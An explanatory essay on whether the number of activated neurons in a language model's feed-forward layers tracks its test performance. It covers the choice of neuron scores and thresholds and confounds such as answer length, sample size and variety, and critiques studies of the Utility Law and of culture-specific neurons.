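# Whether the number of activated neurons tracks how well a language model performs

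## What counts as an activated neuron, and the two opposite claims

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The network contains hundreds of thousands of small units called neurons, each of which takes a numerical value for every token the model processes. Researchers who want to know what a model uses to answer a question often look at which neurons take high values. The simplest method is to count the neurons whose values pass a chosen threshold and compare that count with the model's score on a test. Some researchers report that the count rises with the score, while others report that it falls.

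Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Aware Active Few-Shot Learning for LLMs*, already use counts of activated neurons to choose which unlabelled examples to give to an expert, on the reasoning that an answer which activates many different neurons is more likely to be wrong. Whether the count is reliable enough for this purpose depends on how one counts, and there are many ways to do so.

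### Inside the feed-forward block

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main parts each. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block then processes each token separately.

Its input is a vector x, a list of perhaps four thousand numbers that represents the token at that point in the network. A first matrix K multiplies x and yields a longer list, the hidden layer. An activation function f then acts on each entry of that list; the simplest one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. A second matrix V brings the result back to the original length, and the network adds it to x. Leaving out some constants, the whole block is

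FFN(x) = f(x · K) · V

Each entry of the hidden layer is one neuron, and what stands there after the activation function is the neuron's value for that token.

Many recent models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use a slightly different block that computes two hidden lists, passes one through the activation function, and multiplies the two entry by entry, so that the first acts as a gate on the second. A neuron's value could then mean the gate alone or the product. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) uses the product, taken just before the second matrix. The formula in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains only the gate. A neuron with a large gate value and a near-zero entry in the second list would count as activated by the gate alone but not by the product.

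Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) gave the original reason for counting these units in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, which proposed that the block works as a kind of lookup table. Each neuron has a key, its column in the first matrix, which responds to some pattern in the text. It also has an output vector, its row in the second matrix, which the block adds to the result in proportion to the neuron's value. To test the idea, they took a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, sampled 160 keys, and retrieved the training passages that gave each key its highest values. Graduate students looked for patterns in the top 25 passages for each key and found at least one for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers the passages often just ended in the same word, while in the upper layers they tended to share a topic, such as television shows.

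Even if each neuron is a memory, the number of active neurons is a weaker guide to the number of memories in use than it seems. Geva and colleagues compared each layer's top prediction with the top predictions of its individual neurons, and in at least about 68% of cases it matched none of them. Much of the information is in how the neurons' outputs combine, which a count of active neurons leaves out.

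### Three ways to score a neuron

Before applying a threshold, researchers need to score each neuron. The easiest score to compute is raw activation, which is the neuron's value itself. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses this score. A high raw activation means that the neuron responded strongly to the text, but not necessarily that it pushed the model towards the answer.

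The contribution score tries to close that gap. It goes back to Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. A model's last matrix, the unembedding matrix, holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary, and the model scores a token by multiplying that vector with the final state of the network. One can apply the same multiplication to a single neuron's output:

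contribution = a × (v · u)

Here a is the neuron's value, v its output vector and u the unembedding vector of the token that the model produced. The neuron's contribution, a(v · u), multiplies the token's weight before normalisation by its exponential, so a positive contribution raises the weight and a negative one lowers it. For example, a neuron with value 2 and v · u = 0.3 contributes 0.6, while one with value 5 and v · u = −0.1 contributes −0.5. The second neuron ranks higher by raw activation, even though it lowers the token's weight.

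The contribution score covers only a neuron's direct effect on the model's output and misses any effect that passes through later layers. This is a particular concern in the lower layers. In the 2020 study, the token that a neuron's output vector favoured most almost never matched the actual next word in layers 1 to 10, and began to match more often only from layer 11. But Geva and colleagues found in 2022 that annotators could recognise concepts in the favoured tokens at every depth of two models. So the score is probably meaningful in the lower layers, but less so than near the top.

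The third score, gradient attribution, comes from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They gave BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks, sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is __". For each neuron, they raised the value from zero to its actual level in 20 steps and measured at each step how steeply the probability of the correct answer changed with that value. They then averaged these slopes and multiplied the average by the neuron's actual value. In their formula as written, only one neuron changes at a time, so the result approximates how much the probability of the correct answer would fall if that neuron's value were zero. Unlike the contribution score, this score includes effects that pass through later layers. In its original form, it also requires the correct answer. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models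 Beyond Any Language* (2025) uses a related measure, counting a neuron as activated if removing it changes the model's output representation by more than a set amount.

The choice of score affects which neurons are selected. Dai and colleagues compared their gradient-based method with a raw-activation baseline, tuning both to select about four neurons per fact. For two facts about unrelated relations, the gradient-selected sets shared 0.09 neurons on average, while the raw-activation sets shared 1.92. The neurons selected by raw activation also had nearly the same average value on sentences expressing the fact (2.47) as on random text (2.24), whereas the gradient-selected neurons averaged 0.49 and −0.02. Raw activation seems to have mostly found neurons that fire on any text. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) likewise reports that the size of a neuron's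 value is not much help by itself, and suggests that high values may belong to neurons promoting rival tokens. Both comparisons concern single facts, so a raw-activation count over a whole question set could still measure something useful, but showing that it measures knowledge would require separate evidence.

### From scores to a count

The most permissive threshold rule counts every neuron whose value is above zero. In the 2020 study, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were above zero on a typical input. The rule suits ReLU, which makes many values exactly zero. Zero is a less natural cutoff for smoother activation functions. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples of neurons that stay above zero for every language but behave differently for one of them, a difference the rule misses.

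Other rules rank the neurons by score. A top-k-per-layer rule takes the k highest-scoring neurons in each layer. Ying and colleagues use k = 5, while *Model Utility Law* (Cao, Ying and colleagues, 2025) takes the top thousandth of each layer, so it selects more neurons from wider layers. Both versions include neurons from every layer, even layers that have little effect on the answer. A top-k-overall rule ranks all the network's neurons together, which favours layers with higher scores.

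A neuron can also count as activated if its score reaches a set fraction of the highest score. Dai and colleagues set the threshold at 0.2 of the highest score for each prompt, and *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning* (2025) sets it at 0.1 of the highest score in the whole network for each example. Cao and colleagues describe a version that applies the fraction layer by layer. The number of activated neurons isn't fixed in advance under this rule, and one extremely high score can reduce it.

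An answer usually has more than one token, so researchers must also decide over what stretch of text to set the threshold. With a pooled threshold, they put the scores from all the answer's tokens into one list and apply a single cutoff. Ying and colleagues do this for each layer. Ties aside, an answer can then add at most five neurons per layer, or 160 across the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, regardless of its length. With a per-token threshold, researchers set a new cutoff at each token. Chen and colleagues (2025) keep the 500 highest contribution scores in the network at each token (from a shortlist of 64 per layer), so a longer answer can keep adding neurons.

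The final step is to count the distinct neurons that pass the threshold at least once. A neuron that passes at ten tokens, or on ten questions, still counts once. This total is the union count, and dividing it by the number of neurons in the model gives the activated share. The two measures are equivalent within one model but can rank models differently. For example, a model with 100 activated neurons out of 1,000 has a smaller count than a model with 200 out of 4,000, but twice the share.

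| Work | Score | Threshold rule | Threshold set over | Result reported as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues, 2020 | Raw activation | Above zero | One token | Share of each layer |
| Dai and colleagues | Gradient attribution | 0.2 of the maximum | One blank in a prompt | Neurons per fact |
| Ying and colleagues | Raw activation | Top 5 per layer | Whole answer | Union count over a question set |
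| Cao and colleagues | Contribution | Top thousandth per layer | Whole answer | Activated share over a benchmark |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Contribution | Top 500 overall | Each token | Union count per answer |

Researchers can also count features instead of neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. It rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list in which only a few entries are nonzero, then reconstructs the original activations from that list. Each entry is a feature, meant to stand for one concept. Cao and colleagues repeat their count with features, keeping the top 50 per layer out of about 128,000. Features depend on how the autoencoder was trained, and few models have a public set. Their advantage over neurons may also be smaller than their purpose suggests, since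 *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that ordinary feed-forward units are almost as easy to interpret.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has two layers of six neurons, A to F, and gives a three-token answer. The table shows made-up scores for every neuron at every token.

| Layer and token | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
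| Layer 1, token 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Layer 1, token 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, token 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Layer 2, token 1 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Layer 2, token 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Layer 2, token 3 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The first case uses a pooled threshold that keeps the top two scores in each layer. In layer 1, the two highest of the eighteen scores are 0.9 and 0.8, which belong to A and B. In layer 2, they are 2.0 and 1.8, which both belong to A. The union count is three of the twelve neurons, or 25%.

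The other rule also takes the top two neurons per layer, but at every token. Layer 1 gives A and D at the first token, B and C at the second, and E and D at the third, for five distinct neurons. Layer 2 gives A and C, then A and D, then B and E, for another five. The same scores now give a count of ten and a share of 83%. If the answer had stopped after its first token, both rules would have given a count of four.

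Two rules can also give the same total but select different neurons. A pooled rule that keeps the top four scores overall selects 2.0, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2. These scores belong to three neurons, the same number as under the first rule, but all three are in layer 2. Counting every neuron that rises above zero at some token gives all twelve.

### The two claims

Ying and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B everyday questions about life in different countries, keeping the language fixed, and compared the union count for each country's questions with the model's performance on them. They hypothesized that the more neurons the questions in a given language activate, the better the model performs. They report a correlation of 0.95 for questions in English, which they take to suggest that "the model is likely utilizing more relevant knowledge".

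Cao and colleagues compared different models on the same questions. Drawing an analogy with judging people by their effort as well as their results, they treat the share of neurons a model activates over a benchmark as a measure of its effort, and call it the Model Utilization Index. They claim that a more capable model needs fewer of its neurons for the same work, and call this the Utility Law: "As foundational capability increases, model utilization on a fixed dataset decreases."

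Jiahao Ying and Yixin Cao co-wrote both papers, and the two claims are compatible as stated. A car can burn more fuel on longer trips while a better car burns less on any given trip. But a count alone is hard to interpret, because a high count is a sign of relevant knowledge under one claim and of strain under the other. The papers also differ in what they compare and in the score and threshold they use. Both interpretations go beyond the data, which show only that counts and test scores are correlated.

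A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Near 1 they rise together, near −1 one falls as the other rises, and at 0 there is no linear pattern. Two quantities can correlate without a direct link if a third factor, called a confound, affects both. For example, shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and more years of reading practice. The usual check is to hold the confound fixed. Among children of exactly the same age, the correlation should more or less disappear.

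Answer length can also make neuron counts correlate with performance. Under the per-token rule in the worked example, a one-token answer activated four neurons and a three-token answer activated ten. If a model gives longer answers to the questions it gets right, its count and its score will rise together, even if the count doesn't reflect what the model knows.

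## How length and sample size change a count

Simple arithmetic shows how much a union count can depend on answer length. Take a layer of N neurons and a per-token threshold that selects m of them at every token. Suppose that the selection is random, so that every neuron has the same chance at every token, whatever happened at earlier ones. A given neuron then escapes selection at one token with probability 1 − m/N, and at all T tokens of an answer with probability (1 − m/N)^T. The expected number of neurons that pass at least once is

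expected union = N(1 − (1 − m/N)^T)

A layer of Llama-3-8B has 14,336 neurons, so the top thousandth is about 14. At each token, a neuron has, on average, a 1 in 1,024 chance of being among those 14.

| Tokens in the answer | Expected union in one layer | Share of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.1% |
| 32 | 441 | 3% |
| 256 | 3,172 | 22% |
| 1,024 | 9,065 | 63% |
| 4,096 | 14,074 | 98% |

If neurons activate at random, they carry no information about what the model knows, but an answer of 1,024 tokens still activates about twenty times as many of them as an answer of 32. Length matters most for short answers. Doubling the length from 32 tokens to 64 nearly doubles the count, but doubling it from 4,096 to 8,192 adds less than 2%, because almost all the neurons have already activated.

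Real unions grow more slowly, mainly because neurons don't have equal chances of being counted. Some score highly on almost any text, as Dai and colleagues found when their raw-activation baseline kept picking the same neurons for unrelated facts. If neuron i has its own chance p_i, its expected contribution to the union is 1 − (1 − p_i)^T. For a given m, the total is largest when all the chances are equal, because raising an already high p_i adds almost nothing. For example, suppose the same ten neurons always fill ten of the 14 places at each token, and random neurons fill the other four. After 1,024 tokens, the expected union is about 3,570 neurons, or 25% of the layer instead of 63%. Tokens within one answer also tend to share a topic, which leads to more repeats.

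So the formula is best read as a rough upper limit. But under a per-token threshold, an extra token can never remove a neuron from the union, so longer answers still have an advantage in the count.

### What a pooled threshold counts instead

A pooled threshold, such as the top-five-per-layer rule of Ying and colleagues, removes this advantage of longer answers. The rule selects only five per layer whatever the answer's length, so a longer answer raises the cutoff without raising the count.

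The rule tends to give short answers slightly higher counts. A one-token answer has one value per neuron, so the five places go to five different neurons. In a longer answer, a neuron that scores highly at several tokens can take several places. If one neuron outscored all the others in its layer at every token, an answer of five or more tokens would add only that neuron to the layer's count. A longer answer can therefore raise the count under a per-token threshold but lower it under a pooled one.

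Each question contributes at most 160 neurons in a 32-layer model, so 500 questions can give a total of at most 80,000, about 17% of the neurons in Llama-3-8B. The total would reach that maximum only if no two questions shared a top neuron, and it would stay at 160 or below if every question had the same top neurons. The total therefore measures how much the top neurons differ between questions. A high total could still be a sign of knowledge if the model uses different neurons for different facts, but it doesn't show that the model used more neurons for any one question than for another.

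The definition in Cao and colleagues has the same structure, although its wording is somewhat ambiguous. For each layer, they pool the scores of all neurons at all answer tokens and set the cutoff at the top thousandth. The text bases this fraction on the number of neurons in the layer, so 14 scores per layer make the cutoff in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or 448 in the whole network. If it meant a thousandth of the pooled scores instead, the number that make the cutoff would grow with the length of the answer, and the cap would disappear.

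The paper's own results support this reading. The paper also tests a rule with exactly 15 places per layer. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, this changed the activated share of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only from 3.5% to 3.6%. For Vicuna-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons and so 11 places under the original rule, the share rose from 6.0% to 7.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 18,944 neurons per layer and so about 19 places, it fell from 2.3% to 2.0%. All three shifts are in the direction expected if a thousandth means a thousandth of the layer. If it meant a thousandth of the list, an answer of 100 tokens would have had over a thousand places, and a cut to 15 should have lowered every share sharply.

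This comparison cannot distinguish a pooled threshold from a per-token one, since both could use 14 places. To tell them apart, one has to rely on the formula, which includes all tokens in the list. A remark in the appendix calls the calculation token-level, but in context this seems to mean that each entry is one neuron's score at one token rather than a sum over the answer. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Ying, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of list for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative feed-forward blocks (experts) and send each token through only a few of them.

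### Prompts of different lengths

The length of the prompt can affect a count, as can the length of the answer. Mu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Parallel Multilingual Learning within Large Language Models*, gave models the same text in several languages at once and looked at how many neurons became active. A prompt with five translations is several times as long as the original text, so a count over the whole exchange would have included far more tokens with the translations than without them.

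They therefore counted neurons only at the tokens that the model generated. They reasoned that only these activations contribute directly to the output, and that including the input tokens would leave the results "disturbed by the factor of length" and could lead to wrong conclusions about the prompts. This was a real risk because several of the differences they report are only a few tenths of a percentage point.

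They also avoided the union by calculating the share of neurons with a value above zero at each generated token, then averaging these shares over all generated tokens. A longer answer therefore doesn't automatically get a higher average. Length still has some weaker effects, since long answers supply more of the tokens in the average, and a longer prompt can change the activations at later tokens through attention. Unlike the union, the average doesn't depend on whether the same neurons are active each time. If 27% of neurons are active at every token, the average is 27% either way, but the union would be 27% if the neurons stayed the same and could approach the whole network if they were mostly new at each token.

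### The tests of length

Cao and colleagues tested whether text length affects their index. They divided samples into short and long ones, computed the activated share for sets of 600, 900 and 1,200 samples, and compared the two groups with a Mann-Whitney U test. This test ranks the values from both groups together and checks whether one group's values tend to be higher. Every p-value was above 0.05, and they concluded that text length has no significant impact on the index under these conditions. *Beyond Benchmarks* repeats the comparison with the longer and shorter halves of the samples in each domain, and argues that longer reasoning doesn't inflate the index because the index counts neurons per case and not per token.

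These results are weaker evidence than they may seem. A p-value above 0.05 means that the observed difference would not be very surprising if length had no effect, which can happen because the effect is small or because there are too few data to detect it. A union over 600 answers is a single number, so the test's sample size is the number of separate draws. With three draws of short samples and three of long ones, there are 20 ways to divide the six ranks between the groups, so the two-sided p-value would be 0.1 even if every long draw gave a higher share than every short one. The test also assumes that the draws are independent, but the two coding benchmarks contain only 664 questions between them, so large draws from them share many questions.

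Showing that length makes no practical difference would require an equivalence test. The researcher decides how large a difference would be negligible, say 0.2 percentage points, and checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference between long and short samples lies within that margin. The margin should be small compared with the differences the index is supposed to detect, such as the one on GSM8K between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a share of 3.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 2.3%.

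The pooled threshold is the problem specific to the index. Each answer can fill only a fixed number of places, so the share would probably stay about the same even if long answers involved many more neurons. This is an advantage for someone who wants an index that doesn't grow with length, and the tests are some evidence against a large effect in either direction. But they don't rule out a length effect on counts with a per-token threshold, such as the one Chen and colleagues used in 2025 to compare single answers.

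*Beyond Benchmarks* is also not entirely clear about which length it tested. It introduces the split as a check on the length of reasoning but describes the result as holding regardless of input length. The relevant length is that of the answer, because the index counts neurons at answer tokens.

Splitting one model's samples in half also reveals little about the much larger differences between models. Cao and colleagues limited most models to 1,024 tokens per answer but allowed 8,192 for two DeepSeek models that reason at length. *Beyond Benchmarks* set the limit at 1,024 tokens for models that do not reason at length and 131,072 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models. The GPT-OSS models have very low activated shares, which the paper attributes to strong generalisation. But a very long answer also gives the same few neurons more chances to take several places, which could lower the share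 by itself. Recomputing the shares from answers cut to equal length would show how much of the difference is due to answer length.

### More questions, more neurons

A pooled threshold limits how many neurons one answer can add to the count, but the count can still grow as more answers are included. The union formula applies again, with questions in place of tokens. Cao and colleagues report the following shares for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

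| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Activated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Programming | 164 | 1.5% |
| MBPP | Programming | 500 | 2.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 1,172 | 5.0% |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 1,319 | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 5,000 | 5.0% |
| BIG-bench Hard | Mixed reasoning | 6,511 | 9.0% |
| MMLU | Exams in many subjects | 14,042 | 18.0% |

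The share of neurons activated on MMLU is twelve times that on HumanEval, but MMLU also has 86 times as many questions. Across the seven benchmarks, the activated share has a rank correlation (which uses only the order of the values) of 0.94 with the number of questions, but only 0.20 with the model's accuracy. Seven benchmarks are few, but the number of questions predicts the share far better than accuracy does. Sparse autoencoder features have the same problem. For the base model Llama-3.1-8B, the share of active features rises from 0.4% on HumanEval to 13.0% on MMLU.

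Dividing by the number of questions doesn't solve this. The HumanEval share amounts to roughly 6,900 neurons, or 42 per question, and the MMLU share to about 82,600, or 6 per question. Dividing reverses the order because later questions mostly activate neurons that earlier ones already added. If each question activated 14 random neurons per layer, the formula would give 15% for HumanEval and almost 100% for MMLU. The real shares are far lower, so the same top neurons must recur often, both within answers and between them.

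The Utility Law concerns different models answering the same set of questions, so sample size can't explain it on any single benchmark. Sample size does affect other uses of the index. *Beyond Benchmarks* uses 4,000 MMLU questions and 2,000 from BIG-bench Hard, so its shares on those benchmarks aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Cao and colleagues also extend the curve for six combined benchmarks to a perfect score and get a share of 9.77%, which they suggest may be a lower limit on the share a model needs to use. They warn that the value may be imprecise. It also depends on the number of questions, and would probably be lower with half as many.

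Sample size alone can make the neuron count correlate with performance. Suppose a researcher collects neurons only from the questions that a model answers correctly. A model that gets 800 of 1,000 questions right contributes four times as many answers to the union as one that gets 200 right, so it will tend to have a higher count even if both models use the same number of neurons per answer.

### Variety

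The table also shows that the share depends on more than the number of questions. ARC-Challenge has slightly fewer questions than GSM8K but a higher share, 5.0% compared with 3.5%, and MATH needs 5,000 questions to reach the same share that ARC-Challenge reaches with 1,172. ARC-Challenge covers many areas of science, while GSM8K consists of everyday arithmetic, so the GSM8K questions probably activate many of the same neurons repeatedly.

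Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing equal numbers of samples from different combinations of mathematics, coding and general questions. About 600 samples from all three activated roughly the same share of neurons as 1,200 from just one. Adding coding to mathematics raised the share only slowly, whereas combining less similar abilities raised it quickly. They found a similar pattern for subject domains. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, 600 samples from three domains matched 900 from one, so mixing domains also reduces the number of samples needed in mixture-of-experts models, although by less.

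The total number of neurons activated across several questions depends partly on how much the neurons they activate overlap. Two questions that each activate 160 neurons activate 200 in total if they share 120 of them, and 300 if they share only 20.

Cao and colleagues treat this as useful and propose the activated share as a measure of how diverse a dataset is for a particular model. That seems reasonable while the model stays fixed, but it means that a difference between two question sets could come from their variety instead of from what the model knows about them. Using the same questions doesn't fully control for variety, because the index counts the neurons that activate while the model writes its answers. One model may answer 1,000 questions with a standard phrase each time, while another writes a different explanation for each question.

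### Controls

With a per-token threshold, the most direct way to control for length is to count activated neurons over the same number of tokens from every answer. Using the first 100 tokens is simple, but may leave out the part where a model reaches its result. Choosing 100 tokens at random avoids this, but the chosen tokens are further apart in a long answer, so they are likely to be more varied.

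To control for sample size, a researcher can draw the same number of questions from each set, count the neurons in the union, and repeat this many times to see how much the result varies. Drawing 164 questions at a time from MMLU, for instance, would show how much of its twelvefold lead over HumanEval remains at equal size. Plotting that count against the number of questions is better still, because the curves for two sets can cross. A narrow set whose answers each activate many neurons may lead at 50 questions and fall behind a more varied set at 500. Comparing correct and incorrect answers requires equal numbers of both, and equal numbers of tokens as well if the threshold is per-token.

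When equal lengths are impractical, one can include length as a covariate, which means estimating the relation between count and score after allowing for the relation of each to length. The simplest version is the partial correlation:

r(count, score given length) = (r_cs − r_cl · r_sl) / √((1 − r_cl²)(1 − r_sl²))

Here r_cs is the ordinary correlation between count and score, r_cl that between count and length, and r_sl that between score and length. If these are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, the partial correlation is 0.02/0.48, or about 0.04, so controlling for length almost eliminates a moderate correlation. The formula assumes straight-line relations, but the union of activated neurons grows more slowly as answers get longer. Comparing answers within narrow bands of length, or modelling the curve explicitly, is therefore safer.

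Holding length fixed can also remove some differences in the count that reflect what models have learned. A model that has learned more about a topic may write a longer answer because it includes more facts, and the longer answer may activate more neurons. If the correlation disappears at equal length, the count might still predict the score when lengths vary, but the researcher could get the same prediction by counting tokens.

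The comparison of countries by Ying and colleagues has several of these controls. Each country has 500 questions in a given language, adapted from the same templates, and the instructions for this experiment require a single word or an unbroken phrase. Differences in sample size therefore cannot explain its results, and differences in answer length probably explain little. The comparison does not control for the variety of the answers. A model with little information about a country might repeat the same few foods or sports across many questions, which would lower both its score and the number of distinct top neurons.

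## Comparing question sets and prompts within one model

A model's neurons and weights stay the same from one question to the next, so any change in the number of activated neurons must come from the text, meaning the question, the rest of the prompt or the answer. This makes comparisons within one model easier to interpret than comparisons between models, but a difference in the text can still affect the count for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

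### Everyday questions about seven places

Ying and colleagues changed the questions, using a version of BLEnD, a benchmark about everyday life in different cultures. One question, for example, is at what age children start preschool. Their version covers the United States, China, Spain, Indonesia, South Korea, Iran and West Java, an Indonesian province where many people speak Sundanese. They asked 500 questions in English about each place, built from shared templates. In each of the other six languages, they asked 500 questions about the corresponding place and 500 about the United States.

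Most of the eight models tested did best on questions about the United States, even when the questions weren't in English. In Spanish, for example, Llama-3-8B scored 74.5 on questions about the United States and 58.9 on questions about Spain.

They then applied their top-five-per-layer rule to Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The union count and the score for the English questions had a correlation of 0.95, and American questions had the highest count. It isn't entirely clear which model this result belongs to, because the plot's caption says Llama-3-8B but the legend in the published version says Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

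The axis of that plot runs from 10,000 to 15,000 neurons, or 20 to 30 distinct neurons per question. That is far below the cap of 160 in Llama-3-8B, or 140 in Qwen2.5-7B, which has fewer layers. So most of an answer's top neurons are also top neurons for other answers in the set, and the differences between places come from the minority that vary.

### The case for knowledge

With the language and the number of questions fixed, knowledge is a reasonable explanation for the differences between places. If neurons work as memories, a model that has stored many separate facts about American life but few about West Java should use more neurons to answer questions about American life. For questions about West Java, it would have to reuse the same general associations.

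Some independent evidence also suggests that models have neurons for particular cultures. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke Poech (2025) used 85.2 million tokens of text from six cultures to separate neurons specific to a culture from those specific to its language. They report that models encode different cultures in distinct neurons. Ying and colleagues chose to keep five neurons per layer after a masking test. Switching off the selected neurons hurt performance on these questions much more than on unrelated science questions.

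*Dual Evaluation*, the project page for the work of Ying and colleagues, proposes that neurons specialised for a language give the model better access to knowledge about the associated culture, and that this knowledge may be underused when someone asks in English. On this view, the number of activated neurons measures how much of its relevant knowledge the model accesses.

### How much seven points can show

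Since the English data cover seven places, the correlation presumably has seven points. The usual way to estimate its uncertainty is to convert it to a scale on which the error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.95 and n = 7, z is 1.83 and the standard error is 0.5. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.85 to 2.81, which corresponds to correlations between 0.69 and 0.99. Even the lower end is a fairly strong correlation, so chance is not a good explanation for the result. But the interval assumes that the seven places are independent draws from a larger population, and Ying and colleagues selected them partly for their languages.

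Although there are only seven points, the correlation probably reflects a pattern across several places, not the United States alone. If the other six places showed no correlation among themselves, the United States would have to be more than eleven standard deviations from their average on both measures to bring the overall correlation to 0.95, which seems very unlikely.

The other six languages add much less evidence. Each has only two question sets, and two points always lie on a straight line, so the correlation must be 1 or −1 unless the two counts or the two scores are equal. Each language therefore shows only whether the set with more activated neurons also had the higher score. If each of these six checks per model had an independent 50% chance of coming out as predicted, all six would do so 1 time in 64. The checks aren't independent, though, because they all use translations of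 the same American questions.

Testing more places would give a more precise estimate. The full BLEnD benchmark covers 16 cultures, and a correlation of 0.95 across 16 points would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 to 0.98.

### Length, variety and training data

The instruction to keep answers to a word or phrase removes most of the variation in length, but some probably remains. The name of a Sundanese dish may take four or five tokens where a common English word takes one. Because a pooled threshold tends to give longer answers slightly lower counts, this would lower the count for West Java relative to the United States, consistent with the reported pattern. The effect is probably small, but one could check it by using only the first token of every answer.

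A separate problem is that the Korean instruction tells the model to act as a South Korean explaining the country's culture to foreigners, and doesn't limit answers to one word or phrase. If Ying and colleagues also used it for the American questions, they asked the model to answer questions about the United States in the role of a Korean. The instruction makes the Korean results harder to compare with the rest, but it doesn't affect the 0.95, which comes from English questions.

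The variety of answers is a more serious concern, because a model that knows little about a place may keep repeating the same ones. Suppose every answer activates the same 100 neurons, plus 30 that are unique to the word the model gives. A question set that produces 450 different answers would then activate 13,600 neurons in total, and one that produces 350 would activate 10,600, although each answer activates 130 in both.

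More varied answers might be a result of greater knowledge, in which case the neuron count would still be a valid sign of knowledge. But then a researcher could get much the same information by counting distinct answers, without looking inside the model. To test whether the neuron count adds information, a researcher could compare question sets with equal numbers of distinct answers, or give the model the correct answer to every question and count the neurons that activate while it processes those answers.

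The amount of training data is the hardest factor to separate from knowledge. Models were probably trained on far more text about the United States than about West Java, and Ying and colleagues suggest that this explains the higher American scores. More data could raise the score by teaching the model more facts. It could also raise the count of activated neurons by giving common American names and products their own neurons, whether or not those neurons help with the question. The training data for these models are not public, so nobody outside the companies can measure how much of the text is about each place.

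Even with that information, seven places would be too few to control for the amount of data. A partial correlation of 0.5 between count and score, controlling for the amount of data, would have a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.9. A better test would be to train the same model further on text about one place and see whether the count and score rise together for that place and stay the same for the others.

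The ranking of countries also depends on which neurons one counts. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise uses BLEnD, but selects neurons by their effect on questions about one culture in particular, and finds that South Korea tends to have the most. This is compatible with the result of Ying and colleagues, since knowledge about the United States may be in neurons that also affect questions about other cultures and therefore don't count as specific. So a country's neuron count is not a simple measure of how much a model knows about it.

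### Neurons used in another language but not in English

Ying and colleagues also compared pairs of questions with the same meaning. For each pair, they took the top neurons for the question in, say, Chinese and calculated what share of them were not top neurons for the English version:

specialised share = |N(Chinese) − N(English)| / |N(Chinese)|

Here N is the set of top neurons for one answer, and the minus sign removes every neuron that also appears in the English set. They averaged this share over all the pairs.

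They wanted to explain why models often do better on questions about a culture when asked in its own language. Across the eight models, scores on questions about China were 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English, and scores on questions about Indonesia were 15.7 points higher in Indonesian. For Iran, scores were about one point lower in Persian than in English. If specialised neurons give access to local knowledge, the share of specialised neurons should be higher for local questions than for American ones wherever models do better in the local language.

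That is broadly what they found. In Llama-3-8B, the share was higher for local questions in Chinese, Indonesian, Persian and Korean, where the model had the advantage, and lower in Sundanese, where it did not. They report that Qwen2.5-7B also fits the pattern in Chinese, Korean, Persian and Sundanese. The pattern therefore holds in nine of the twelve combinations of model and language. Coin flips would give nine or more about 7% of the time, so the result is suggestive, but not strong evidence by itself.

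Spanish is an exception, which Ying and colleagues attribute to its similarity to English. Similarity could explain why Spanish has a low specialised share overall, but it's less clear why it would keep the share from being higher for questions about Spain than for American ones. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) give another reason to doubt the explanation in *Sharing Matters*. They translated the same inputs into ten languages and found that German shared about as many neurons with Chinese as with French in the upper layers of BLOOMZ-7B.

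Averaged over the six languages, the specialised share was 57% in Llama-3-8B, 67% in Llama-3.1-8B and 66% in Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison between the two Llama models is more useful, because they have the same number of layers and neurons and the later one supports other languages better. If each answer has 160 top neurons, the difference between these two models is about 16 neurons. Ying and colleagues propose that developers could track the specialised share during training as a sign of how well a model uses its multilingual knowledge.

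These percentages would be easier to interpret with a baseline from two English wordings of the same question, which might also have quite different top neurons. If 40% of them differed, a share of 57% would be much less notable. A model that answers "rice" in Chinese and "bread" in English will also use different neurons partly because its answers differ, as they must whenever it is right in one language and wrong in the other. Comparing only pairs with the same answer in both languages would remove this effect.

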